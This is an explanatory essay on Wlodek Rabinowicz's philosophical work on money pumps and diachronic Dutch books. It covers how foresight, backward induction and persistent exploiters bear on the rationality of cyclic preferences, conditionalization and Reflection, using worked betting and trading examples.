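# Wlodek Rabinowicz on money pumps and diachronic Dutch books

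## Sure-loss arguments and the objection from foresight

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the person who makes it, that leaves her with what she started with, minus payments. It works on someone whose preferences run in a circle. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the person who takes it, that together guarantee that she loses money. It works on someone whose degrees of belief break certain rules. Philosophers have used Dutch books since the 1920s and money pumps since the 1950s to argue that such beliefs and preferences are irrational.

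Wlodek Rabinowicz, a philosopher at Lund University in Sweden, has worked for decades on whether beliefs or preferences are irrational if they let somebody drain a person of money, and whether the answer changes if she sees the scheme coming. In *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), he splits the traditional view of circular preferences into the claim that a person who has them is open to exploitation and the claim that this openness proves the preferences irrational. He accepts the first claim but doubts the second.

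A pragmatic argument defends a rule for beliefs or preferences on the ground that breaking it leads to a guaranteed loss. The agent is the person whose beliefs or preferences are at issue, and the exploiter is the person who makes her the offers. In *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch Books* (2006), Rabinowicz traces the idea of such arguments to a 1926 remark by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey. Ramsey wrote that anyone whose degrees of belief violated the laws of probability could have "a book made against him by a cunning bettor" and would lose in any event.

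### Bets and Dutch books

A bet on a proposition has a price, which the buyer pays, and a stake, which she collects if the proposition is true. A bet is fair for an agent if she would either buy or sell it at that price. Suppose she considers $9 a fair price for a bet with a $20 stake. Her betting rate is then 9/20, or 0.45, which Dutch book arguments treat as her probability for the proposition. Given that probability, she expects to break even, since 0.45 × $20 − $9 = 0.

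The method works only when the sums are small enough that one more dollar matters about as much as the last. It also can't be applied to some people, who have no fair bets because the most they would pay for a bet is less than the least they would sell it for. Rabinowicz mentions both difficulties but still works with fair bets.

Probabilities for a proposition and its denial should add up to 1. Suppose an agent gives 0.51 to rain tomorrow and 0.51 to no rain. She will pay 51 cents for a bet on each that pays $1 if it wins. She then spends $1.02 and gets back exactly $1 whether or not it rains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* works out this loss with the same figures.

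The exploiter can also buy bets from the agent. Say she gives probability 1/2 to a home win in a football match and 1/2 to a draw, but only 3/4 to "home win or draw", where consistency would require 1. He sells her a bet on each of the first two for $10 and buys from her a bet on the third for $15. Each bet pays $20 if it wins. She is $5 down before kick-off, and she stays $5 down whatever the result. If the home side wins or draws, she collects $20 on one bet and owes $20 on another, and if the away side wins, nobody collects anything.

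These are synchronic Dutch books, because the exploiter offers all the bets at one time. An agent who can add up the combined payoffs would surely turn the package down. She loses only if she decides on each bet separately instead of on all of them together. Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, calls this disunified decision-making.

In a diachronic Dutch book, the exploiter spreads bets over time against an agent who breaks a rule connecting her beliefs at different times. One such rule is conditionalization, which requires an agent who learns E, and nothing more, to make her new probability of A equal to her old probability of A given E. A commuter who thinks she has a 0.8 chance of being late if there is a rail strike should move to 0.8 when she learns only that the strike is on. If she plans to move to 0.5 instead, she breaks the rule. According to *Reflecting on Diachronic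 Dutch Books* (2016), David Lewis proved that an exploiter can make a Dutch book against an agent who follows any other updating rule, at least in certain natural learning situations. Paul Teller published the proof in 1973, crediting Lewis, who did not publish his own version until 1999.

The other rule is Reflection, which Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. It concerns what an agent thinks now about what she will think later. If P is her probability today and P′ her probability at some future time, Reflection requires that

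P(A given that P′(A) = k) = k.

Reflection requires someone who plans to check the weather forecast tomorrow morning to assign rain a probability of 0.7 now, conditional on her assigning it 0.7 after she checks. The principle is harder to accept for a guest who expects that after four glasses of wine she will be 95% sure she can drive home safely. While sober, she puts little trust in that future opinion, so she violates Reflection, apparently with good reason. Van Fraassen's Dutch book still works against her, because it doesn't depend on why an agent violates the principle.

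### How preferences come to run in a circle

An agent has cyclic preferences if she prefers y to x, z to y, and x to z (x ≺ y ≺ z ≺ x). Such preferences can arise in ordinary ways, though they can look like a symptom of simple confusion.

George Schumm described three boxes of Christmas tree ornaments, x, y and z. Each box holds a red ball, a blue ball and a green ball, in shades that differ from box to box. The agent cannot tell two close shades apart, though she can tell apart shades that lie further from each other, and then she likes one better. Among the red balls, for instance, y's shade lies between the other two. She sees no difference between x and y, and none between y and z, but she does see that x's red is nicer than z's. If the blue and green balls follow the same pattern with the boxes in different positions, her comparisons come out like this:

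| Boxes compared | Red balls | Blue balls | Green balls | Box she prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x and y | no visible difference | y nicer | no visible difference | y |
| y and z | no visible difference | no visible difference | z nicer | z |
| z and x | x nicer | no visible difference | no visible difference | x |

She combines the colours using only the principle that a box which is better in one respect and equal in all the others is better overall. The principle is hard to object to, yet her preferences are cyclic.

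Other ways of combining respects also produce cycles. Rabinowicz shows that if the agent prefers whichever option is better in a majority of respects, a hundred options compared in a hundred respects can form a cycle in which each option beats the one before it in ninety-nine respects. So the agent may have reasons for each preference in the cycle. Critics of cyclic preferences need some further ground for calling them irrational, and the money pump was meant to provide it.

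### What the exploiter may know

Anyone can lose money to someone who knows more. A buyer who overpays for a car because the seller hid the rust has not reasoned badly. Rabinowicz therefore makes it a fairness condition on every pragmatic argument that the exploiter knows no more than the agent. Otherwise the agent's loss might come from ignorance, and we could learn nothing from it about her beliefs or preferences.

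The condition is demanding. An exploiter has to know the agent's probabilities to design a Dutch book, so she has to know them too, and people do not always know how strongly they believe things. Rabinowicz grants this and leaves it aside. The exploiter's plan matters more here. If he has a schedule of offers in mind, the agent must know that schedule before the first offer arrives, so she can use it when choosing. In this debate, foresight means both knowing the whole schedule in advance and using that knowledge.

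This gives the defender of cyclic preferences an obvious reply, which Frederic Schick made in 1986, that an agent who sees where the trades are heading will refuse to go on. Rabinowicz quotes Schick's remark that the agent "need not act as if he wore blinders." We have to work through the agent's choices to find out whether the reply is correct.

### The standard pump, solved backwards

Suppose the agent owns box x and has the cyclic preferences above. The exploiter offers her y in exchange for x and a small payment ε, say one dollar. If she accepts, he offers z for y and another ε. If she accepts again, he offers x for z and a third ε. He stops making offers the first time she refuses. Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published the original example of this kind in 1955.

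Write y−ε for the outcome in which she owns y and has paid ε once, and so on. The payments must be too small to upset her preferences:

x ≺ y−ε ≺ z−2ε ≺ x−3ε.

She also prefers more money to less, so x−3ε is worse for her than x. Finally, we assume that x−3ε is worse for her than y−ε. We can't infer this from her other preferences, even though she prefers y−ε to x and x to x−3ε, because such inferences fail when preferences are cyclic.

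A short-sighted agent looks only at the trade in front of her. She prefers y−ε to x, z−2ε to y−ε, and x−3ε to z−2ε, so she accepts each trade as it is offered. She ends up with the box she started with and three dollars less.

An agent with foresight can use backward induction, working out her last choice first and then each earlier choice in light of the later ones. An agent who predicts her later choices this way and bases her current choice on them is a sophisticated chooser.

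| Offer | Outcome if she refuses | Outcome if she trades | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third (x for z) | z−2ε | x−3ε | trade |
| Second (z for y) | y−ε | x−3ε, because she would also take the third offer | refuse |
| First (y for x) | x | y−ε, because she would refuse the second offer | trade |

So she trades once and stops, keeping y−ε. She has paid a dollar for a box that she prefers to her old one even after the payment, and nobody has exploited her.

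If she instead preferred x−3ε to y−ε, she would take the second offer as well as the third. Foreseeing this, she would compare x with x−3ε at the first offer and refuse the offer, so the pump fails in either case.

The result holds for any pump that ends at the first refusal, however many boxes and trades it involves. The agent can keep what she has, free of charge, by declining the first offer. Because she has worked out all her later choices, she knows where accepting would lead, and she would accept only if she preferred that final outcome to what she has now. Such a pump therefore cannot leave her with something she likes less than what she started with.

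Rabinowicz also proves that the agent will stop trading before she completes the first cycle. Suppose she completed it, or traded even further, and ended up with some option. She must have held that option earlier, during the first cycle, when she had paid less for it. Since she foresaw where further trading led, she would have stopped then and kept the option at the lower price.

Critics of backward induction question why an agent should expect herself to choose rationally at points she could reach only by choosing irrationally. This objection doesn't affect the three-trade pump, because the only such point is the third offer. Her choice there ends the series, so she doesn't have to predict any later choices. The objection is a real concern in longer pumps, though Rabinowicz thinks that an agent who is confident enough in her rationality at the outset could treat a few earlier irrational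 choices as isolated mistakes.

The same defence seems available against a diachronic Dutch book. The agent knows which bet the exploiter plans to offer later, so she turns down the early bets and the scheme fails. Isaac Levi, a philosopher at Columbia University, argued along these lines in 1988, and Patrick Maher did so more explicitly in 1992.

### Who wrote what

Edward McClennen argued in 1990 that a sophisticated chooser escapes the money pump, although he favoured the resolute chooser, who picks a plan for the whole series of choices and carries it out. Rabinowicz (1995), in *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too*, corrected McClennen's argument and reached the same conclusion. The paper's main subject was how foresight and commitment to a plan can be combined.

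Rabinowicz changed his mind in the autumn of 1997, when he was thinking about a draft by the philosopher Howard Sobel. He found that a persistent exploiter, who keeps making offers even if the agent refuses the earlier ones, can pump a sophisticated chooser after all. This is the main result of his 2000 paper, which came out twice that year, first as a preliminary report in a Lund University volume and then, revised, in a collection that Michael Almeida edited. Brian Skyrms had made the corresponding point about diachronic Dutch books in 1993, but Rabinowicz learned of it only after finishing his own paper.

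The next article in the sequence, *Money Pumps and Diachronic Books* (*Philosophy of Science*, 2002), is by Levi. It is easy to confuse with Rabinowicz's reply, which has almost the same title with Levi's name in front. Levi argues that attempts to defend acyclic preferences and conditionalization by the threat of a money pump "fail to prove their claims". His reason, in brief, is that the agent in these schemes never passes over a better option that she has at the moment of choice.

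Rabinowicz answered in 2006, in a volume of essays on Levi's philosophy that also contains Levi's rejoinder. He developed the answer in *Pragmatic Arguments for Rationality Constraints* (2008) and again in the 2014 paper, which discusses the rejoinder. In all three, he argues that pragmatic arguments support only the conditional advice that an agent who wants to decide on offers one at a time had better follow these rules.

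In the latest paper, *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) construct a pump that works against a sophisticated chooser without repeating any offer and relies on a less disputed form of backward induction. They take no position on whether falling victim to it would show that the chooser's preferences are irrational, a question they say would need a separate paper.

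## The diachronic Dutch book against an agent who sees it coming

Suppose an agent is about to test-drive a used car. Let E be the proposition that the car will make a grinding noise, and A the proposition that it needs a new gearbox. Her probability for E is 1/5, and her probability for A given E is 3/4. If she heard the noise, conditionalization would move her probability for A to 3/4. But she tends to play down bad news, and the rule she actually follows would move it only to 1/2.

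### Lewis's bets

David Lewis's Dutch book makes use of that gap. Before the drive, the exploiter sells her two bets:

- a bet on E, which costs $1 and pays $5 if E is true;
- a bet on A conditional on E, which costs $15 and pays $20 if both are true. If E is false, he refunds the $15.

Both prices are fair by her probabilities, since 1/5 of $5 is $1 and 3/4 of $20 is $15. If the car makes the noise, the exploiter comes back after the drive and offers her $10 for a bet on A with a $20 stake. By then she gives A a probability of 1/2, so this price also seems fair to her, and she sells.

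| What happens | Bet on E | Bet on A conditional on E | Bet on A, sold later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E and A | +4 | +5 | −10 | −1 |
| E but not A | +4 | −15 | +10 | −1 |
| Not E | −1 | refund | no offer | −1 |

If E is true, she has bought a bet on A for $15 and sold it back for $10, so she loses $5 whether or not the gearbox is sound. The bet on E turns this into a loss of $1 whether or not E is true. She pays $1 for that bet in either case, and if E is true it pays her $5, which offsets the $5 she lost on the gearbox.

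Skyrms (1993), in *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?*, gives the book in general form, with a stake of $1. For any stake, the loss is

stake × P(E) × (P(A given E) − her new probability of A),

which here is 20 × 1/5 × 1/4 = 1. If her rule would move her too far instead of not far enough, the exploiter buys the conditional bet from her before the drive and sells her the bet on A afterwards. She still buys the bet on E.

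The exploiter has to know the agent's rule before the drive, and the fairness condition is met only if she knows it too. Mahtani (2015), in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, shows why the book must target a rule and not just any change of mind. Someone thinks in the morning that a cricket match has a 1/2 chance of being cancelled. Dark clouds gather, and by lunchtime she thinks the chance is 3/4. Anyone who knew in the morning that this would happen could have bought a £1 bet on cancellation from her for 50p and sold it back to her at lunchtime for 75p. She would have lost 25p for certain, although she responded sensibly to the clouds. Lewis's exploiter has no such advantage, because he knows how the agent would respond to the noise but has no better idea than she does whether it will occur.

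An agent who updates by conditionalization, and whose probabilities obey the usual laws, is safe from diachronic Dutch books. Skyrms explains that an exploiter could get any result he gets by betting with her on both days by betting only on the first. He would then need a synchronic Dutch book, and there is none against her.

### The same bets against Reflection

Rabinowicz takes this example, including its figures, from the philosopher David Christensen, who used it against an agent who violates Reflection. The bets, prices and stakes are the same as above, but E is now the proposition that tomorrow the agent's probability for A will be at most 1/2.

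She again gives E a probability of 1/5 and A a probability of 3/4 conditional on E. Reflection requires the second probability to be at most 1/2. The exploiter sells her the first two bets today and, if E is true, offers her $10 for the third tomorrow. She will accept, because E is the proposition that she will then give A a probability of 1/2 or less. She loses $1 in every case, as in the table.

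Philosophers dispute Reflection because of agents like the guest who distrusts her judgement after four glasses of wine. Rabinowicz's example is an agent who expects to be brainwashed. An investigator might have strong evidence of a fraud and fear that the culprits will brainwash her into doubting it. If she gives the fraud a probability of only 1/2 tomorrow, the brainwashing will be the cause, and her evidence will be as good as it was before. So she seems right to keep her probability for the fraud at 3/4, conditional on her giving it 1/2 tomorrow.

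She still loses the dollar, because van Fraassen's Dutch book works whatever her reasons for violating Reflection.

### Refusing today's bets

According to Levi and Maher, an agent who knows the exploiter's schedule will refuse today's bets. Maher represented the agent's choice as a decision tree in which accepting leads to a sure loss and refusing leads to no gain or loss.

Skyrms denies that this reveals a mistake in Lewis's theorem. In the theorem, the agent announces her fair prices and honours them, and the exploiter doesn't have to tell her his plans. But the objection leads Skyrms to examine a stricter test, in which the exploiter must disclose his whole strategy and the agent may use it in deciding which bets to accept. He then shows that the Dutch book passes this test.

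Maher's tree gives refusing a value of zero because it assumes that the exploiter gives up if she refuses. His strategy was to offer $10 for the bet on A whenever E occurs, and it did not depend on her having bought anything. This is what makes him a persistent exploiter. (In the money pump, he persists by repeating the trade she refused.)

Suppose, then, that she refuses today. If E is false, nothing more happens and she keeps her money. If E is true, she will sell the bet on A for $10, because she will then think it a fair price. By her present probabilities it is a bad one, since she expects to pay out 3/4 of $20, or $15. Refusing today therefore has an expected value of

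1/5 × (10 − 15) = −1.

Accepting today's bets also costs her $1, so she has no reason to prefer accepting or refusing. The exploiter can make her prefer accepting by adding a small premium ε to each bet she accepts. If ε is 10 cents, she expects to lose 98 cents by refusing today and 78 cents by accepting. She accepts, and loses 70 cents if E is true and 80 cents if it is false. The exploiter is certain to profit as long as three premiums total less than $1.

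As Skyrms concludes, "'Seeing it coming' does not help." The agent's trouble comes from the sale she will make tomorrow if E is true, and she can't prevent that sale by refusing today's bets. Today's bets protect her against its worst result, because the conditional bet pays her the $20 she would owe if A were true.

### Why the exploiter would stay

This reply would be weak if the exploiter had nothing to gain by coming back after a refusal, because the agent could then treat his announcement as an empty threat. Skyrms therefore considers an exploiter who starts with the same probabilities as the agent and updates by conditionalization. If E occurs, he gives A a probability of 3/4 and values the bet at $15. She is willing to sell it for $10, so he expects to gain $5, less any premium, whether or not she bought anything the day before. He needs no information that she lacks.

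Skyrms also lets the agent choose her updating rule before any betting starts. If she chooses conditionalization, she and the exploiter always agree on prices, and neither can expect to gain from the other. Any other rule gives her an expected loss, so she does better by choosing conditionalization.

Skyrms doesn't discuss violations of Reflection in this paper, but Rabinowicz extends the reply to them. The exploiter has the same reason to stay as before. He hasn't been brainwashed, so when he learns that the investigator's probability has dropped, he still gives the fraud a probability of 3/4 and is glad to buy at $10. But the advice to choose a better rule in advance is of little use to the investigator, since she doesn't get to choose what the brainwashing will do.

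### Whether dominance is enough

So far the agent has relied on backward induction. She predicts that she will sell tomorrow if E is true, and decides today on that basis. Rabinowicz argues that she can reason this way even though she doubts her future judgement, because she needs to trust only that she will act sensibly on her later beliefs, however foolish they may be.

He goes on to argue that she doesn't need the prediction at all, because "a simple dominance reasoning is enough." His argument has two conditions. She must believe that her choice today will not affect the exploiter's later offer, and she must expect to respond to that offer in the same way whatever she does today. Today's two bets are fair, so together they have an expected value of zero before the premiums and 2ε with them. That advantage stays the same whatever she does tomorrow:

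| Today's choice | Expected value if she would sell tomorrow | Expected value if she would refuse tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Buy both bets | −1 + 2.2ε | 2ε |
| Buy neither | −1 + 0.2ε | 0 |

The extra 0.2ε in the middle column is the premium on the later sale, which she has a 1/5 chance of making.

In his 2014 paper, Rabinowicz calls this reasoning statewise dominance, which he defines as getting a better result in every state, "whatever happens." That is too strong if the results are the sums of money she ends up with. Assuming that she would sell tomorrow if E were true, they are:

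| What happens | Buys both bets today | Buys neither today |
|---|---|---|
| E and A | −1 + 3ε | −10 + ε |
| E but not A | −1 + 3ε | 10 + ε |
| Not E | −1 + 2ε | 0 |

Refusing leaves her better off in two of the three cases, and she gives those two a combined probability of 17/20. Accepting has the higher expected value only because it saves her from losing about $10 in the remaining case.

The claim is correct if we compare expected values and vary only her later choice. That is all Rabinowicz needs to avoid backward induction, which many philosophers distrust. But the agent must be guided by expected value, and she can't reason that accepting is bound to turn out better.

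The second condition also leaves her a possible escape from the sure loss, which is to buy today's bets if doing so would cause her to refuse tomorrow's offer. Rabinowicz mentions this possibility but thinks it unsafe to rely on, because buying the bets might instead make her more willing to sell. She would also escape if she could settle all three choices today and refuse everything. Levi later emphasized that Skyrms's agent cannot do this.

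### How much the book proves

Skyrms draws modest conclusions from Lewis's theorem, which concerns an agent who has an updating rule and knows which observations she might make. For such an agent, conditionalization is the only rule that avoids a Dutch book. The theorem doesn't show that everyone must have an updating rule, and other kinds of learning may need other models.

Skyrms also agrees with Maher that rationality doesn't require an agent to avoid Dutch books regardless of the consequences. He discusses Ulysses, who expects that the Sirens' song will convince him that it is safe to sail on. Ulysses could bring this change of mind into line with conditionalization by deciding now that, if he hears the song, sailing on will certainly be safe. This would avoid the Dutch book but put his ship at risk. Skyrms thinks Ulysses has no obligation to do this, and that the disadvantages of being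 exploitable have to be weighed against those of the remedy.

Mahtani wants a test by which violating the probability laws is incoherent but violating Reflection is not. She borrows it from logic, where a set of sentences is inconsistent if they cannot all be true, however we interpret their non-logical words. On her proposal, a set of bets shows an agent to be incoherent only if she would lose money under every interpretation of the sentences she is betting on. The agent who pays 51 cents each for $1 bets on rain and on no rain fails the test, because exactly one of the bets pays whatever "rain" means, and she loses two cents.

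The Dutch book for Reflection no longer guarantees a loss under such reinterpretation. Suppose the agent gives A a probability of 0.4 tomorrow, so the exploiter makes his last offer. If "probability" in the sentence for E means twice her actual probability, the sentence is false, because 0.8 is more than 1/2. She loses $1 on E, gets her $15 back, and sells the bet on A for $10. If A is false, she finishes $9 ahead.

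Mahtani finds that the book for conditionalization passes, because E is no longer about the agent's own probabilities. This depends on her assumption that the sentence the agent learns is true under every interpretation. Without that assumption, the exploiter could again end up buying a bet on A after refunding the conditional bet.

Mahtani still leaves open whether agents must conditionalize, because people forget things. Someone who is certain today that she is eating meatballs may have no idea a year from now what she ate. Conditionalization would require her to stay certain, yet she hardly seems incoherent. Mahtani suggests that the exploiter should perhaps know only how the agent would respond to new evidence if she kept all her old evidence. The Dutch book would then support a weaker rule that allows for forgetting.

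Pust, in *Dutch Books and Logical Form*, thinks that the test misses some cases of incoherence. It is surely incoherent to doubt that x is taller than z while being certain that x is taller than y and y is taller than z. But if "taller than" could mean "next to", bets on these sentences would no longer guarantee a loss. Pust also argues that "my", "now" and probability terms may count as logical words, since some logics deal with them. Their meanings would then stay fixed, and the book for Reflection would pass the test after all.

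Michael Rescorla objects that people bet on what a sentence means, so other possible meanings are irrelevant. In *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (*Noûs*, 2023), he rejects the Dutch book argument for Reflection on other grounds. The exploiter must find out the agent's later probability without error. If it has dropped to 1/2 and the exploiter fails to notice, he makes no further offer, and the agent wins $9 if A is true.

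Errors can make Lewis's book fail too, but Rescorla can repair it. After the test drive, whatever the exploiter and the agent believe about the noise, the exploiter offers to buy back the bet on A in its conditional form, with a refund if E is false. If the agent is certain of E, she thinks $10 is a fair price, and if she is certain that E is false, she doesn't object because she expects a refund. She loses $1 in either case, even if she and the exploiter are both wrong about E. Rescorla proves that no similar repair can work against every violation of Reflection, because an agent who obeys the probability laws and conditionalizes is immune. This result offers the investigator little protection, since she doesn't expect to conditionalize.

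Zollman and Dorst (2024), in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, consider agents who do not know their own probabilities. They trace the disagreement over Reflection to whether everyone involved knows that such an agent will still act reliably on those probabilities. In their example, if a coin lands heads, an agent will learn this tomorrow. If it lands tails, she will learn nothing and still give heads a probability of 1/2. Her future probability for heads is therefore 3/4 on average, but her present one is 1/2, which violates Reflection. If she knew her own probabilities, she could notice tomorrow that she was still unsure and infer that the coin had landed tails.

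An exploiter who sees her prices can take advantage of this. He buys a $1 bet on heads from her today for 50 cents. If her price is still 50 cents tomorrow, he knows that the coin landed tails and sells her two such bets at that price. She loses 50 cents however the coin lands. She could protect herself by drawing the same inference from her own price, but then she would no longer violate Reflection. Both inferences require that her prices reliably show her probabilities. If they don't, her violation of Reflection can persist, and Zollman and Dorst think it may be rational. If the exploiter has to fix all his offers in advance, without reacting to her prices or choices, he cannot make a Dutch book against her.

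Zollman and Dorst show that agents who will know their own probabilities cannot escape this way. The investigator is such an agent if the brainwashing changes her opinion of the fraud but leaves her aware of what that opinion is. The exploiter can commit today to offering $10 tomorrow for the bet on A conditional on E. If her probability has dropped, she will know it and sell. If it hasn't, she will know that he must refund the bet, and she will agree because it costs her nothing. She loses a dollar either way.

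## The money pump with repeated offers

An agent with foresight escapes the standard money pump because her first refusal ends the offers. Rabinowicz changes only this feature, so that if she refuses a trade, a persistent exploiter offers it to her again at the next stage.

There are three stages, and she starts with box x. Whenever she holds x, the exploiter offers her y, whenever she holds y he offers z, and whenever she holds z he offers x, each time for a payment of ε. Her final outcome depends only on how many times she trades, and it doesn't matter when. With no trades she keeps x, with one she has y−ε, with two z−2ε, and with three x−3ε. Her preferences are the same as before:

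x ≺ y−ε ≺ z−2ε ≺ x−3ε ≺ x.

### Seven choices, from last to first

The agent could face one choice at the first stage, either of two at the second and any of four at the third, depending on what she has done so far. A sophisticated chooser works through them from the bottom up:

| Stage | Her earlier moves | She holds | Outcome if she refuses | Outcome if she trades | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
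| 3 | trade, trade | z−2ε | z−2ε | x−3ε | trade |
| 3 | trade, refuse | y−ε | y−ε | z−2ε | trade |
| 3 | refuse, trade | y−ε | y−ε | z−2ε | trade |
| 3 | refuse, refuse | x | x | y−ε | trade |
| 2 | trade | y−ε | z−2ε | x−3ε | trade |
| 2 | refuse | x | y−ε | z−2ε | trade |
| 1 | none | x | z−2ε | x−3ε | trade |

No offers follow the third stage, so she takes the box she prefers there. At the second stage, she knows that she will trade at the third whatever she does now. If she refused, she would therefore end up having made one fewer trade, with a box she likes less. The same is true at the first stage, where refusing would lead to two later trades and z−2ε, while trading leads to x−3ε.

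So she trades every time and pays three dollars for the box she started with. She knows she could have kept it for nothing by refusing three times. But refusing the first offer wouldn't achieve this, because she would accept the next two.

Sobel (2001) reaches the same result in *Money Pumps* for an imaginary agent called George, whose cyclic preferences Sobel thinks can be reasonable. George avoids a standard pump by using backward induction, but the same reasoning leads to his being pumped in Rabinowicz's version.

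Every comparison in the table is between neighbours in the cycle so, unlike in the standard pump, we don't need to know how she ranks x−3ε against y−ε. It also doesn't matter whether she could choose sensibly among all four outcomes at once, since the exploiter never gives her that choice.

### Any number of stages

Rabinowicz proves that the agent will trade at every stage of such a pump, however long it is and however many boxes the cycle contains. He uses induction on the number of remaining stages.

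At the last stage she trades, because she prefers the box on offer and nothing comes afterwards. Now consider any earlier stage, with m stages after it, and suppose we have already shown that she would trade at all m whatever she does now. If she has traded k times so far, refusing now will lead to k + m trades in total, and accepting will lead to k + m + 1. The extra trade gives her the next box in the cycle for one more payment, which she prefers, so she accepts. The same argument applies to each stage in turn, from the second-to-last back to the first, so she trades at every stage.

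The proof's one assumption about payments is that paying another ε never reverses her preference for the next box, however many times she has already paid. In the three-stage pump this has to hold only up to three dollars. A hundred rounds with three boxes would cost her $300, and by then she might care more about a dollar than about the difference between two boxes of ornaments. The exploiter has to end the series before that happens, which limits how much he can take from her.

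### The pump and the Dutch book compared

| | Diachronic Dutch book | Pump with repeated offers |
|---|---|---|
| How the exploiter persists | If E is true, he offers to buy the bet on A even if she refused the earlier bets | He repeats a trade that she refused |
| Does her present choice alter later offers? | No | Yes, because he offers the box that follows the one she holds |
| What changes over time? | Her probability for A | Nothing, since her preferences stay fixed |
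| Who pays the small sums? | He pays her a premium for each bet | She pays him for each trade |
| Does she need backward induction? | No | Yes |

Rabinowicz regards the two kinds of persistence as versions of one idea, because each prevents the agent from stopping the scheme early. But the exploiter's profit in the pump consists entirely of the agent's small payments, while in the Dutch book he profits from the prices of the bets and gives a little back to her as Skyrms's premium.

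To illustrate the last row, Rabinowicz wrote in 2014 that trading at the first stage benefits the agent because she will trade at both later stages. If she were going to trade only once later, he added, she should refuse the first offer. We can check this by supposing that she will make the same number of later trades whatever she does now:

| Number of later trades | Outcome if she refuses now | Outcome if she trades now |
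|---|---|---|
| 0 | x | y−ε |
| 1 | y−ε | z−2ε |
| 2 | z−2ε | x−3ε |

She prefers the outcome on the right in every row, including the row with one later trade, so on this reading Rabinowicz's illustration is mistaken.

Her predictions do matter when the number of later trades depends on whether she trades now. If trading now would lead to two later trades and refusing would lead to only one, she has to compare x−3ε with y−ε, and she should refuse. The two numbers can differ in six ways. In two of these, both choices lead to the same outcome, and in the other four she does better to refuse. So she has reason to trade now only if she expects to make the same number of later trades either way.

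Skyrms's agent relies on a similar assumption when she reasons by dominance, since she must expect to respond to tomorrow's offer in the same way whatever she does today. That is easy to accept, because tomorrow's offer will be the same bet at the same price. In the pump, trading now changes the later offers, so the agent needs a reason to think she would accept the same number of them whether or not she trades now. Backward induction gives her that reason, and Rabinowicz is right that his pump depends on it.

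### Trusting oneself after a mistake

This dependence is a weakness. The standard objection to backward induction is that it requires an agent to trust that choices will be rational even at points she could reach only by choosing irrationally. *Grappling With the Centipede* (Rabinowicz 1998) gives two reasons why such trust seems unreasonable in games. Irrational choices may weaken a person's disposition to choose rationally, and they give everyone a reason to doubt what she will do next. Both reasons also apply to a single agent who has to predict her own choices.

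In 2000, Rabinowicz argued that the short standard pump avoids this objection, and he added in a note that his remarks also apply to the new pump. In 2014, Dougherty pointed out in *A Deluxe Money Pump* that the new pump is more exposed to it. By backward induction, the agent should accept the first offer, so refusing it is a mistake. To evaluate that refusal, she must work out what she would do at the second stage after making it. Her choice there would depend on what she then expected to do at the third stage, having just seen herself choose badly.

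Rabinowicz can again reply that a confident agent would dismiss the refusal as an isolated mistake, but Dougherty notes that this reply doesn't work for agents who are less sure of themselves. Even a fairly confident agent might doubt that two refusals in a row were a coincidence, and backward induction requires her to predict that she would trade after those too.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, constructs a case in which such doubts stop the pump. Suppose the agent expects that if she took the first offer, she would foolishly refuse the next two, and that if she refused the first, she would take the next two. Taking the first offer would then leave her with y−ε and refusing it with z−2ε, so she refuses. Given her expectations, taking the first offer would be a mistake. She therefore predicts foolish choices only after a mistake, which the critics say she may do.

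She still ends up paying two dollars for z, although she preferred x to z even before the payments. In Gustafsson's version, the only charge is for the trade that would return her to x. She never makes that trade, so she pays nothing, but she too gives up x for a box she likes less.

Dougherty's own pump avoids backward induction. The agent starts with one box of each kind. The exploiter offers her y for x and a small payment, then z for y, and then x for z. He makes all three offers whatever she does. Each trade replaces one of her boxes with one she prefers and leaves the others unchanged, so she does better to accept each offer, whatever she decides about the other two. If she accepts all three, she has the same boxes as before and less money.

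This works only if her preferences between boxes don't depend on what else she owns. Someone who already has y, for example, may not want a second y. Her choices must also have no causal influence on one another. Dougherty thinks this condition is met as long as her choices don't change her preferences and she chooses solely on the basis of those preferences. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz object that one choice might damage her rationality, so that she perversely refuses a later trade because she prefers to accept it.

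### Passing up a sure gain

Another way to meet the objection is to keep backward induction without having to predict what the agent would do after a mistake. In *A centipede for intransitive preferrers* (2001), Rabinowicz describes a decision problem that allows this.

It takes its name from the centipede game, invented by the economist Robert Rosenthal, in which two players take turns to stop or go on. Both would gain by going on for a while, but backward induction implies that the first player should stop at once. Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, shows that she will stop at once if it is common knowledge at the start that the players will choose rationally at the points they reach, without assuming anything about their rationality at other points.

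Rabinowicz's version has only one player, who holds x and has the usual cyclic preferences. This time the offers run backwards round the cycle. She can trade x for z, then z for y, and then y for x, and she receives a reward of ε for each trade. A refusal ends the series. The rewards are too small to make up for getting a worse box:

x+3ε ≺ y+2ε ≺ z+ε ≺ x.

She would refuse the third trade, because she prefers y+2ε to x+3ε. Accepting the second trade would therefore leave her with y+2ε, so she would refuse the second trade too and keep z+ε. Since she prefers x to z+ε, she refuses the first trade and keeps x. If she had made all three trades, she would have x and three dollars.

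Rabinowicz calls a decision problem BI-terminating if every choice that backward induction recommends ends the series. In such a problem, it is enough to assume that the agent stays rational, and trusts herself to do so, as long as she has made no irrational choice, so she needn't trust herself after a mistake.

He suggests that forgoing a sure gain is as bad as accepting a sure loss. But nobody has exploited the agent, since she ends with what she started with. In 2001 Rabinowicz still thought that exploiting an agent with cyclic preferences would require a problem that isn't BI-terminating, and he said much the same in 2014.

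### Paying at the first offer

"The Upfront Money Pump", which Gustafsson and Rabinowicz published in 2020, shows that this was wrong. The agent again holds x. The exploiter first offers her x−ε, so she can pay a dollar and keep her own box. If she refuses, he offers her z for x, and if she refuses that, he offers her y for x. The offers end as soon as she accepts one. The payment is small enough that she prefers x−ε to z.

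| Offer | Outcome if she refuses | Outcome if she accepts | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third (y) | x | y | accept |
| Second (z) | y, because she would accept the third offer | z | accept |
| First (x−ε) | z, because she would accept the second offer | x−ε | accept |

She hands over a dollar at once and gets nothing for it.

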